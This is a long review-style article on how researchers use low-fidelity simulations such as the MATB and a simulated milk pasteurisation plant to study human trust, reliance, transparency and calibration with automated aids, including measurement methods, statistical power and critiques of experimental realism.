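# Low-fidelity simulation in the study of trust and reliance on automation

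## What do trust, reliance, transparency and fidelity mean, and how are they measured?

Low-fidelity simulation is a research method in which people carry out a simplified version of a job, usually on a desktop computer or online, while an experimenter varies one or two features of it. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, use it to study automation, which is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include autopilots and programs that mark suspicious bags on airport X-ray screens. Researchers study how people use automation because they often rely on it too much or too little. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators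 rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with both cases, and later researchers have largely adopted its vocabulary.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Participants who stand to lose nothing from an aid's errors have little occasion to trust it, so experimenters add stakes. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) give as examples performance bonuses in a simulated pasteurisation plant and the threat of attack on a simulated convoy in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to thirty measures.

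Researchers have defined trust in different ways. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention, and others have equated it with the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See separate these meanings using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or acting on its output. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because setting it up would take longer than the manoeuvre. An operator with four jobs to do at once may leave a controller running even though she does not trust it. An experimenter who treated use as a measure of trust would misjudge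 how much each of them trusts the automation.

Compliance is a narrower term that means following a particular alert, prompt or recommendation. In 2001, Meyer distinguished it more sharply from reliance. In his usage, an operator complies with a warning system by acting when the alarm sounds and relies on it by doing nothing while it is silent. The two can change separately, because frequent false alarms give the operator a reason to stop complying, while missed faults give her a reason to stop relying on the silence.

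In Lee and See's model, people form beliefs from information about the automation's performance (how well it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for), and these beliefs shape their trust. Trust, together with workload, perceived risk and self-confidence, then affects whether they intend to use the automation. Using it gives them new information, which can change their trust. Self-confidence is especially important because operators tend to prefer manual control when they are sure of themselves and doubt the machine.

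Such a loop can amplify small differences. A slightly wary operator leaves an automatic pump controller off, never sees how it performs and so gains no reason to change her mind, while a slightly more willing colleague switches it on, watches it work and trusts it more. Trust also has inertia. Lee and Moray fitted a first-order differential equation to operators' behaviour in a simulated process plant. In such an equation, trust closes a constant proportion of the remaining gap to its new level in each unit of time, so it changes fastest at first and then more slowly. The equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the operators' reliance. Ratings taken one minute and twenty minutes after a fault may therefore differ even though the machine has not changed in between.

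Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. It is poor if a person trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver who trusts lane-keeping on a dry motorway and distrusts it in snow has more specific trust than one who trusts the car in general.

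### Two operators with the same score

Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, and disuse means rejecting it when one should use it. Appropriate reliance avoids both. The rate at which the person and the aid together reach the right answer is an incomplete measure of appropriate reliance, as a small example shows.

Suppose an aid judges whether each of 100 bags contains a weapon and gets 80 of them right. Operator A accepts every recommendation. Operator B accepts 68 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

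| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 0 | 12 |
| **Right decisions (of 100)** | **80** | **80** |
| Errors of misuse | 20 | 8 |
| Errors of disuse | 0 | 12 |
| Agreement with the aid | 100% | 76% |

Both operators are 80% accurate, but A adds nothing to the aid, while B catches most of its mistakes and also rejects some good advice. Their accuracy differs when the aid's reliability changes. If B still accepts 85% of correct recommendations and rejects 60% of wrong ones, an aid that is right 60% of the time leaves B 75% accurate and A 60% accurate. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, A is 95% accurate and B about 84%. If *p* is the aid's reliability, A's accuracy is *p* and B's is 0.85*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), so the two are equal only at *p* = 0.8. Even then, B is the better operator if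 accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

The agreement rate separates A from B, but it is a poor guide on its own. An operator who rejected 24 recommendations, all of them correct, would also agree with the aid 76% of the time, but would get only 56 decisions right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported agreement. Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure shows how people behaved when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Thirteen of the experiments did report over-reliance separately, and eight reported under-reliance.

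Counting misuse and disuse separately still leaves out what the operator would have decided alone. B's column in the table fits a person who never looks at the aid and merely happens to agree with it in 76 cases. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants for a decision before showing them the advice, and then let them revise it. Researchers can then compute two ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

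- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person began wrong, the aid was right and the two disagreed, the share in which the person switched to the aid's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person began right and the aid was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose B initially disagreed with 30 of the 80 correct recommendations and then accepted 18 of them, and initially disagreed with 15 of the 20 wrong ones and kept her own answer on 12. Her relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 12/15, or 0.8. The aid has raised her correct decisions from 65 to 80. A person who ignores the aid and reaches the same final answers scores 0 and 1, and has gained nothing from it. However, the ratios leave out every case in which person and aid initially agreed, including those in which both were wrong. Asking for a prior decision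 also changes the task, since few pilots or ship's officers commit to a judgement before they look at the display.

People can also make errors of misuse without showing bad judgement. If A would get only 60 decisions right alone, and cannot tell the aid's good recommendations from its bad ones, her best policy is to accept them all. Lee and See likewise accept that reliance on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will lead to some wrong outcomes. An experimenter therefore needs to know how well people do without the aid before judging how they use it.

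### Questionnaires, ratings and behaviour

According to Kohn and colleagues, the most frequently used published questionnaire is the checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Respondents rate twelve statements about a system, some favourable (it is reliable, it has integrity) and some unfavourable (it is deceptive, it may do harm). Because the checklist is long, researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end of the experiment, when respondents remember the episode less clearly. Critics have found that it produces a positive bias and is less sensitive than some alternatives. They also dispute its assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, since some analyses find that they are two separate factors.

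Propensity-to-trust scales, such as Merritt and Ilgen's commonly used six-item scale, measure a person's general tendency to trust machines. They help explain why participants begin with different levels of trust, but a score taken before the session cannot reflect what a participant learns from using a particular aid, and propensity has less influence as the participant gains experience.

A single rating is quicker than a long questionnaire. Lee and Moray asked their operators, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?", and also asked how confident they were in their own manual control. A still shorter method asks only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last report. Researchers can repeat such questions dozens of times in a session to follow changes in trust, which they cannot do with a long questionnaire. However, each question interrupts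 the task, and a single item provides no internal check on whether people answer consistently. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often used scales they had written themselves, usually with one item, which makes results from different laboratories hard to compare. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) notes that ratings and behaviour move closely together in some studies and diverge in others.

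Behavioural measures do not interrupt the participant. An experimenter can log how often a participant agrees with the aid, how long she leaves the automation engaged, how much work she delegates to it, how often she takes over and whether she checks the raw data. The log does not show why she did any of this. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) raises the objection that one person may accept a recommendation with high trust and another may accept it with low trust, so the choice alone does not reveal the level of trust. A participant may also leave the automation engaged because her workload is heavy or the switch is awkward to use, and some agreement is coincidental because she would have made the same choice without the aid.

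Gaze measures have similar limits. Researchers treat fewer and shorter glances at an automated task as a sign of trust, and eye trackers can now record these glances without much disturbance. The method works when the automated task has its own area of the screen or cockpit and the glances occur when trust is relevant. A bored operator may look often because she has nothing else to do. Kohn and colleagues advise pairing any behavioural measure with self-report, which seems right because the two have different weaknesses.

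Researchers can use these measures to assess calibration only by comparing them with what the system can do. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) examined how 96 papers made that comparison. Most commonly, researchers compared average trust in a more reliable and a less reliable system, and took higher trust in the more reliable one as evidence of calibration. But people could show this difference and still overtrust both systems. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, which has a related flaw. If participants expect aids to be right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time when the true figures are 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is 30 points too low.

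Eighteen papers compared participants' behaviour with an ideal. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants earned credit for finding dangerous vehicles in a set of images quickly and accurately. They could check each image themselves or delegate it to an aid. Because the experimenters knew the aid's reliability, they could calculate how many images it was best to delegate. They counted delegating 18 images as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust. This approach comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance as defined above. But a participant who delegates 18 images may only want less work, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, and nobody has measured whether that participant trusts the aid too much.

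In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose to measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. In their online game, a player and a robot called Otto sort shapes on a conveyor belt. The player decides what percentage of the work to hand over and rates her trust in Otto after every 20 pieces. Otto's capacity is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the round. They have published the design but no results. Otto misses pieces when it runs out of time but never sorts one wrongly, so the game cannot show how players calibrate to an aid that misleads them.

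### Transparency

Transparency is how much a display shows about what the automation is doing, its reasons, its uncertainty and its predictions. For example, a planner for uncrewed vehicles might display only "Send vehicle 2". A more transparent display would add that vehicle 2 has the most fuel, that it should arrive in about nine minutes, and that wind makes this estimate uncertain. The recommendation and its chance of being correct are the same in both cases, so an experimenter can vary transparency and reliability separately.

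Lee and See's account of trust gives a reason to expect transparency to help, since people need information about a machine's performance, process and purpose to match their trust to it. These terms correspond only loosely to the ones used for transparency. Lee and See use "purpose" to mean why the designers built the system, whereas the "why" on a display is usually the reason for the current recommendation, which belongs to process. They also warn that making information available will not by itself produce appropriate trust. People sometimes weigh evidence analytically, but they also judge a machine by its category or reputation and by how it makes them feel, so a display has to suit how people take in information.

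Experimenters normally set transparency themselves by building two or more versions of a display. They use a manipulation check to test whether participants noticed the difference. They can ask people how well they understood the system, as in some of the nine items of the Trust in Automated Systems Test. They can also ask a factual question, such as where vehicle 2 will go next, which is harder to answer from a vague impression.

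### Kinds of fidelity, and the range of simulations

None of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed reported a field study, so nearly all the findings in this literature depend on how closely a simulation matches the real work. That closeness is called fidelity. Writers on simulation often cite *From Gaming to Training*, by Alexander, Brunyé and colleagues (2005), when they distinguish its several kinds. Physical fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the layout, sights, sounds and feel of the real equipment. Functional fidelity is how closely the simulated equipment's responses to the user match those of the real equipment. A replica cockpit with dead switches has high physical but low functional fidelity, while a plain screen of numbers driven by an accurate model of an aircraft has low physical but high functional fidelity. Psychological fidelity is how closely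 the demands on the person, and the person's reactions, match those of the real work. *Thoughts on Training Fidelity*, by the firm ShadowBox Training, reduces these three kinds to whether a simulation looks, acts and feels real, and adds a fourth, cognitive fidelity, for the realism of its decisions and judgements. Here, psychological fidelity includes cognitive fidelity.

The simplest simulations are written scenarios, in which people read about an automated system and state what they would do. Online tasks add repeated decisions and penalties for errors, even if only lost points. Desktop programs add simultaneous tasks that compete for the participant's attention. A part-task simulator reproduces one portion of a job in detail, such as steering and lane-keeping with a real wheel and pedals. A full-mission simulator runs an entire flight or voyage with realistic controls and procedures,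 often with professional crews. Live systems go further, with real equipment and real danger, but the experimenter has much less control. The labels vary, and Lee and See use "microworld" for any simplified version of a real system that keeps its essential elements, including fully immersive driving simulators.

The best-known desktop program is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, which Comstock and Arnegard developed at NASA's Langley Research Center. *Always in (partner) action?* (2025) describes the open-source version as a "low-fidelity flight simulator" with four tasks that run at the same time:

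- Tracking: the participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting circle near the centre of a cross-hair.
- System monitoring: she watches four gauges and two coloured buttons, and presses a key when an indicator strays too far or a button changes colour.
- Communications: she listens to radio messages, ignores those addressed to other aircraft, and sets one of four radios to the frequency that her own messages specify.
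- Resource management: she switches pumps on and off between six fuel tanks so as to keep two of them at the right level.

The program scores missed signals, the circle's distance from its target and the deviation of the fuel levels. To study reliance, an experimenter can automate one task, usually system monitoring, and make the software miss some faults. The share of those faults that the participant catches shows how closely she was still watching. *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology* notes that people who have never flown can take part because the cockpit is so simple.

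A simulation can look unrealistic and still make realistic mental demands. Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists designed for research, looks nothing like a cockpit, but its players must divide their attention among several demanding, overlapping tasks. In *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994) tested whether practice at the game would carry over to the flying of cadets in the Israeli Air Force flight school. They based their case for the game's relevance on an analysis of the skills that flying requires, not on its appearance. Cadets who had played the game performed significantly better in actual flight than a control group who had not.

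That result concerns skill, and it doesn't show that people would trust an automated aid in the game as they would in the air, where a mistake can kill them. Also, not every task that divides attention captures what matters in a job. A 2025 study that used the MATB gives its finding in its title, *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets*.

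## Why start with a simple simulation?

Researchers who want to know how pilots treat an autopilot usually begin with a desktop simulation such as the MATB rather than by watching pilots at work. In a simulation, they can decide what each participant sees, know what she should have done, and test enough people to tell a real effect from chance. But the MATB leaves out most of what makes flying dangerous, and critics object that this control removes the conditions to which operators have adapted.

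### What control provides

In the field, several things usually change at once. An airline that installs a more informative display probably also has newer aircraft and different training, so if its pilots overrule the automation more often, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. In a desktop simulation, an experimenter can randomly assign people to two versions of a planner for uncrewed vehicles that differ only in a few added lines giving reasons. If the groups differ by more than chance allows, the added lines caused the difference. But the lines also take time to read, and participants may do worse at their other tasks for that reason alone.

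The experimenter also knows the right answer on every trial, having decided in advance which bags hold weapons and which the aid will misjudge. Without that knowledge, nobody could tell misuse from disuse. In real work, the right answer often stays unknown. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant will abscond on bail. If the judge keeps the defendant in custody, nobody learns whether he would have absconded. Similarly, a ship's officer who turns away when a collision alarm sounds may never learn whether the alarm was false, because a false alarm can look like a narrow escape afterwards.

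An experimenter can observe misuse only when the automation is wrong, and good equipment is seldom wrong. If an autopilot failed once in 10,000 flights, an observer would have to watch about that many to see one failure, and no airline would let an experimenter cause one with passengers aboard. In a desktop simulation, the automation can miss 50 faults in an afternoon without hurting anyone. A score based on only a few failures is mostly noise. If an operator tends to catch half of the faults that the automation misses, her score has a standard error of 22 percentage points after five faults and 7 points after 50. However, frequent failures also change the behaviour that the experimenter wants to measure, because a person who sees a fault every few minutes comes to expect faults, unlike a pilot whose autopilot has worked for years.

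Researchers can also run a simple simulation before the system exists. A team choosing between four displays for an uncrewed ship can script the ship's behaviour, or have a hidden colleague play the automation, and discard the worst displays before anyone writes the control software. However, the scripted ship will fail only in ways the team has thought of.

### How many people an experiment needs

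The argument from cost is mainly statistical. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, using a two-sided test that wrongly reports a difference in 5% of experiments when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

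where 1.96 comes from the 5% criterion, 0.84 from the 80% power, and *d* is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. Exact calculations add one or two people per group. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *d* = 0.5 means that the groups differ by 5 points on average.

| Effect size *d* | People in each of two groups | Total | Total if everyone uses both displays |
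|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 | 34 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 788 | 199 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Researchers who also want to know whether a display helps more with a reliable aid than with an unreliable one need four groups. To detect a difference of 0.5 between the two benefits, they need about 126 people in each group, or roughly 500 altogether.

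Studies of working professionals rarely reach such numbers. Dhami and colleagues describe studies of 7 livestock experts, 18 judges, 19 labour arbitrators, 21 highway engineers and 28 general practitioners. Pilots and ship's officers are no easier to recruit, since they work irregular hours, are often away and cost their employers money when they are not working. An experimenter who splits 20 pilots into two groups has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and reaches 80% power only for effects of about 1.3. With ten people per group, a difference must also be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant, so a true effect of 0.5 would look nearly twice its size whenever the experiment detected it. For an online task, an experimenter can recruit several hundred people in a few days.

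The last column of the table shows that a study needs fewer people when each person uses both displays. Researchers can then compare each person's two scores, and 34 people can replace 128 if those scores correlate at 0.5. But a pilot who has just watched an aid fail under one display will carry her doubts into the next session. Reversing the order for half the pilots does not fully remove this problem if failures affect trust more than successes do.

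### When artificiality does no harm

Testing a large sample of students on a simple task may still give a precise answer to the wrong question. *In Defense of External Invalidity*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Douglas Mook, addresses this complaint. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it, and Mook argued that many experiments make no claim to it. They test whether something a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory does happen there. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could cling to a wire "mother" that fed them or a cloth one that did not. A theory of the time held that infants become attached to whatever relieves their hunger, but the monkeys preferred the cloth mother. This result was evidence against the theory even though no wild monkey faces such a choice.

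Much research on automation can use this defence. For example, one theory is that people stop checking an automated gauge only because other tasks keep them busy. If students with nothing else to do also stop checking it, the theory is wrong as stated, however little they resemble pilots. Mook adds that an artificial finding can show what is possible, even if it rarely happens, and that artificiality sometimes strengthens a generalisation. If people overlook faults on a screen with four gauges after being clearly told to watch them, they are unlikely to do better with a more crowded panel, although trained crews may scan it more carefully.

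His defence does not cover using such results to estimate quantities. If students miss 40% of an aid's errors, that result refutes the claim that people always notice the errors. But a designer often needs to know what share a ship's officer would miss, and the students' 40% is not an estimate of that.

Making the laboratory look more like the workplace may not make its results more likely to generalise. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on experiments about aggression, gives more weight to what participants take their actions to mean than to surface realism. Even with excellent graphics, a participant who thinks of a crash as lost points may take risks that she would never take in a real aircraft. The article treats whether a given result generalises as an empirical question, so how realistic a study is does not settle the matter in advance.

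In a 2002 article on simulated task environments, Wayne Gray distinguished high-fidelity simulations, scaled worlds, synthetic environments and simple laboratory tasks. He compared them on how easily researchers can use them, how much of a real system they preserve and how well they engage participants. A scaled world keeps some of the relationships that matter in a job and deliberately drops others. On this view, experimenters should choose a level of realism by asking which features their research question needs. In *The Functional Task Environment*, Gray, Neth and Schoelles (2006) defend controlled tasks more bluntly, comparing a demand that cognitive scientists give them up to a demand that particle physicists abandon accelerators and study billiard balls in a game of pool. The comparison is only partly apt because people, unlike particles, adapt how they work to the task, which is the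 subject of much of the chapter.

Microworlds are small simulated systems that change over time, partly by themselves and partly in response to the participant. In Berndt Brehmer's fire-fighting task, for example, fires keep spreading while the participant decides where to send her units. According to Funke's summary, Brehmer and Dietrich Dörner (1993) claimed that microworlds avoid both the narrowness of laboratory tasks and the disorder of fieldwork, because they can resemble real work closely and still let the experimenter control what matters. The simulated process plant that Lee and Moray used to track operators' trust is also a microworld.

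In a microworld, unlike in isolated trials, participants must deal with the consequences of their bad decisions. *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* acknowledges that microworlds unavoidably lose some realism. They also lose some experimental control. A participant who lets a fuel tank run low in the fifth minute faces a different problem in the tenth minute than one who kept it full, so no two people do quite the same task, and the best action at a given moment may be hard to define.

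### Brunswik's objection

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought that most experiments studied the wrong thing. He held that people adapt to surroundings in which every cue is fallible and many cues go together, so an experiment that breaks up those patterns no longer shows how people work. He also observed that psychologists select participants carefully but test them on whatever tasks are convenient. In a passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reproduces, he asks researchers to sample "stimulus situations" from defined environments just as they sample people from defined populations. He called this representative design. His student Kenneth Hammond states that an observer may generalise only to the circumstances or objects she has sampled. Hogarth, who applies the argument to economics, warns that tests in abstract settings generalise only to "abstract realities".

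According to Dhami and colleagues, Brunswik criticized how experimenters "tie" and "untie" variables. They tie variables when two causes can only change together. For example, if an experimenter makes a warning system less reliable by having it miss more faults, it also sounds fewer alarms, and participants may be reacting to that instead. Experimenters untie variables when they combine every level of one factor equally often with every level of another, which removes correlations that exist in real life. Those correlations matter for automation. A real vision system tends to fail in fog or glare, so an experienced operator can learn to doubt it in those conditions. Many simulated aids fail at random, so nothing warns participants. They will accept errors that the operator would have suspected, and the experiment will overstate misuse.

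Research on overconfidence shows how much the choice of questions can affect results. Experimenters had often asked people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities is larger, and found that they were more confident than accurate. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that researchers had been picking questions with surprising answers. Their participants answered 52.9% of a selected set of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 66.7%. On questions about randomly sampled pairs of German cities, they answered 71.7% correctly, with an average confidence of 70.8%. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, even after controlling for difficulty. An experimenter who chooses an automated aid's mistakes by hand could produce overtrust in the same way.

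Direct comparisons of how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases are less conclusive. Dhami and colleagues found nine such comparisons, six of which reported a difference. In one comparison, livestock experts appeared to use between 9 and 11 features when they rated 64 pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated photographs. However, there were only eight photographs, so the study could hardly have detected the use of more features.

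Brunswik's own method is hard to carry out. In 1944 he had an experimenter accompany a student for four weeks, stop her at random moments and ask her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at, 180 times in all. He admitted that a thorough programme would need "huge, concerted group projects" and that he had not precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling. That population is especially hard to define for automation, because a random sample of a pilot's hours with an autopilot would contain almost no failures, while a sample of failures alone would not show how rare they are.

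Hammond proposed a compromise in which researchers measure the statistical structure of the real task, including which cues are available, how they vary together and how well each predicts the outcome, and then reproduce that structure in the laboratory. He and his colleagues had 21 highway engineers judge the safety of 40 real roads from ten features, presented as film strips, bar graphs or formulas. The bar graphs looked nothing like roads, so their physical fidelity was low, but the set of cases was still representative. Similarly, a desktop experiment could use a plain screen with an aid that fails in fog as often as the real one does.

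Kim Vicente brought the argument to human factors in 1997. He described research ranging from tightly controlled experiments, through more complex laboratory tasks and realistic simulators, to descriptive field studies, and complained that his discipline concentrated on the controlled end. He wanted researchers to move between all these kinds of study, including experiments. Payne and Blackwell (1997) answered him in the same issue of *Human Factors* with *Toward a valid view of human factors research*.

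Defenders of simple tasks have the stronger argument about causes. An experiment with random assignment and a known correct answer can show that a display changed behaviour in a given task, and can refute a theory that predicted otherwise. It can also show that a failure is possible, which is sometimes enough to justify a precaution. But Brunswik and Vicente are right that such an experiment cannot establish the size of an effect in the workplace, or even its direction where operators depend on cues that the simulation has removed. Adding participants would not help, because those cues would still be missing.

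Simple simulations are cheap enough that experimenters can use several tasks, although most use only one. Using several gives a better estimate of an effect's average across jobs. Suppose a display's effect averages 0.5 across all the jobs in which people might use it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between jobs. An experiment with 394 people per group on a single task measures the effect in that task with a standard error of about 0.07. But the standard error for the average across jobs is about 0.31, nearly all of it due to the choice of task. Spreading the same people over ten tasks drawn at random from those jobs would reduce it to 0.12. Researchers disagree about how to choose the tasks. Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed mapping the possible experimental conditions and sampling them systematically. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Representative design*, reply that this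 cannot guarantee that results will hold outside the laboratory, and that Brunswik's method addresses the problem directly.

### Simulations without people

Some researchers have replaced the participants with computer agents. Each agent has a trust score and a rule for changing it after a success or an error. In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 agents, each making 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. The assistant was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. It gave either no explanation, its confidence, a reason, or its confidence and a reason along with its uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between trust and reliability was 0.454 with no explanation and 0.261 with the fullest one.

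Hani and colleagues report, as confirmation of their model, that trust fell more sharply after errors than it rose after successes. They had set the average rate of loss at 0.30 and the average rate of gain at 0.10, so this result was an assumption. The benefit of transparency is harder to trace because the article gives no equation for it. Under a common rule for such models, a success closes 10% of the distance between trust and 1, and an error removes 30% of the trust that remains. Trust then settles around

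*T* = 0.10*r* / (0.10*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the assistant's reliability. This gives 0.75 for an assistant that is right 90% of the time and 0.33 for one that is right 60% of the time. With full transparency, the agents ended at 0.86 and 0.58, much closer to the truth. If the program used a rule of this kind, its authors must have made transparency change the rates or pull trust towards the correct value. The 42.5% reduction in error then reflects how strong they made that influence, and gives no evidence about drivers.

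Statistical significance cannot help here, since a programmer can make any difference significant by running more agents. Agents with full transparency made 72.1% correct decisions, slightly below the average of about 73.3% they would have achieved across the three assistants by accepting every recommendation. The program does seem to have produced one result that nobody set directly: the gap was largest for the assistant that was right 70% of the time. Hani and colleagues suggest that this assistant's successes and errors were roughly equal in number, but that describes the 60% assistant better.

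*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) models five people and five robots who share tasks for about 33 simulated hours. Kalluri took several of the model's settings from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) and then tested the model against the same meta-analysis. Four of the eight correlations fell within the meta-analysis's margins of error, but they are weak support for the model because Kalluri had tuned it to the same source.

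Kalluri started the team with the worst robots at a trust level of 70 out of 100 and the team with the best robots at 20. Trust then rose by 3 points with the worst robots, which were 40% reliable, and by 18 points with the best, which were 90% reliable, as one would expect. Kalluri's finding that trust was highest in the first team, at 73, and lowest in the second, at 38, therefore reflects the starting values. The better robots were also more transparent and communicated more often. Because these variables were tied, in Brunswik's terms, the comparison cannot support Kalluri's suggestion that transparency made up for low trust.

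Kalluri also got a result he didn't expect. He had set each failure to lower trust 1.5 times as much as a success raised it, yet total losses of trust were only 0.07 to 0.55 times total gains. He attributes this partly to the scarcity of failures, but losses were also smaller than gains for robots that were only 30% reliable. Those robots should fail more than twice as often as they succeed, so losses should be about 3.5 times gains if nothing else affected trust. Some other part of the program, perhaps the robots' status messages, must have been adding trust.

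Kugele argues in *Virtually Impossible* that simulated humans can yield knowledge about real ones only if the two are alike enough in how they control their behaviour, in their surroundings and in their histories. Kugele also argues that nobody can currently defend claims of such similarity. Agent models can still help researchers work out what a theory of trust implies before they recruit participants. Kalluri proposes laboratory studies that vary the weight and frequency of failures, and Hani and colleagues also call for experiments with people.

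## What have simple simulations shown about reliability, trust and use?

Kalluri, like Hani and colleagues, built agents so that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. That assumption comes from experiments with people. Neville Moray, Bonnie Muir and John Lee ran some of the earliest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using a simulated milk plant. Later researchers have confirmed some of their findings and failed to reproduce others.

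### The milk plant

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a version of the plant rebuilt for a replication. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as she can. She sets the steam by hand, but can type in the pump rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller.

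Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control error made it run at a different rate from the one requested, and a display error made its gauge show the wrong rate. Either error could be constant or variable. In the rebuilt plant, a constant error added 10% and a variable error was random. An operator can correct for a constant control error by requesting about 9% less than she wants, but she can't correct for a variable one this way.

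Muir and Moray found that operators used the automatic pump when they trusted it and ran it by hand when they did not. They also watched it less as they trusted it more. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even an error that did not harm the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to its other functions but not to separate equipment.

To follow trust over time, Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, had operators run the plant for 60 trials over three days and rate their trust after each one. The plant now had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could switch each of them between manual and automatic control. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply at each fault. It then recovered over several trials, but not to its earlier level. Lee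 and Moray modelled this with a time series, in which each rating depends partly on the one before. In simplified form,

*T*ₜ = *aT*ₜ₋₁ + *bP*ₜ − *cF*ₜ

where *T* is trust, *P* is the plant's output, *F* is the size of any fault, and *t* is the trial. The coefficient *a* determines how long a fault matters. If *a* were 0.6, a single fault that took 3 points off trust would still be costing 1.8 points on the next trial and about 0.6 points two trials after that.

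John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant in which operators rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5, and leaves the pump on automatic. If a fault cuts her trust to 4, she should take over. But if the fault also makes the plant harder to run by hand and her self-confidence falls to 3, she has reason to leave the automation on. According to *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real automated system, operators in the pasteurisation research did turn to unreliable automation during faults that they could not manage themselves.

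The model that closely fitted these operators' reliance combined trust, self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator towards manual or automatic control. Trust alone must therefore explain less of their behaviour than the whole model does. In the third experiment, the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so they did more than improve the model's fit.

Jieun Lee's replication found a weaker link between trust and use. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions and then ran nine versions of the plant, one for each combination of control and display error. Three let the vat run dry, which left nine to analyse. The correlation between trust and time spent on automatic control was 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. The significance test treated 324 runs as independent, although they came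 from only nine people. Three of the nine used only manual control and three used only automatic control. Since these six never switched, changes in their trust had no effect on their choice of mode, and the correlation largely reflects differences between people.

In the replication, display errors affected trust more than control errors did. Average trust was 83 out of 100 when the gauge was accurate and 75 when it varied at random, while pump errors had no detectable effect on overall trust. The replication also contradicted Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. They had found that trust depended at first on faith that the pump would cope in future, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. For the Tsukuba students, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. FORRT's catalogue entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* records this as a failed replication.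 The failure concerns the order in which trust develops and provides little evidence about whether trust predicts use. The evidence about the order is also weak, because with nine people and three closely correlated ratings, small chance differences in the sample can determine which rating predicts best.

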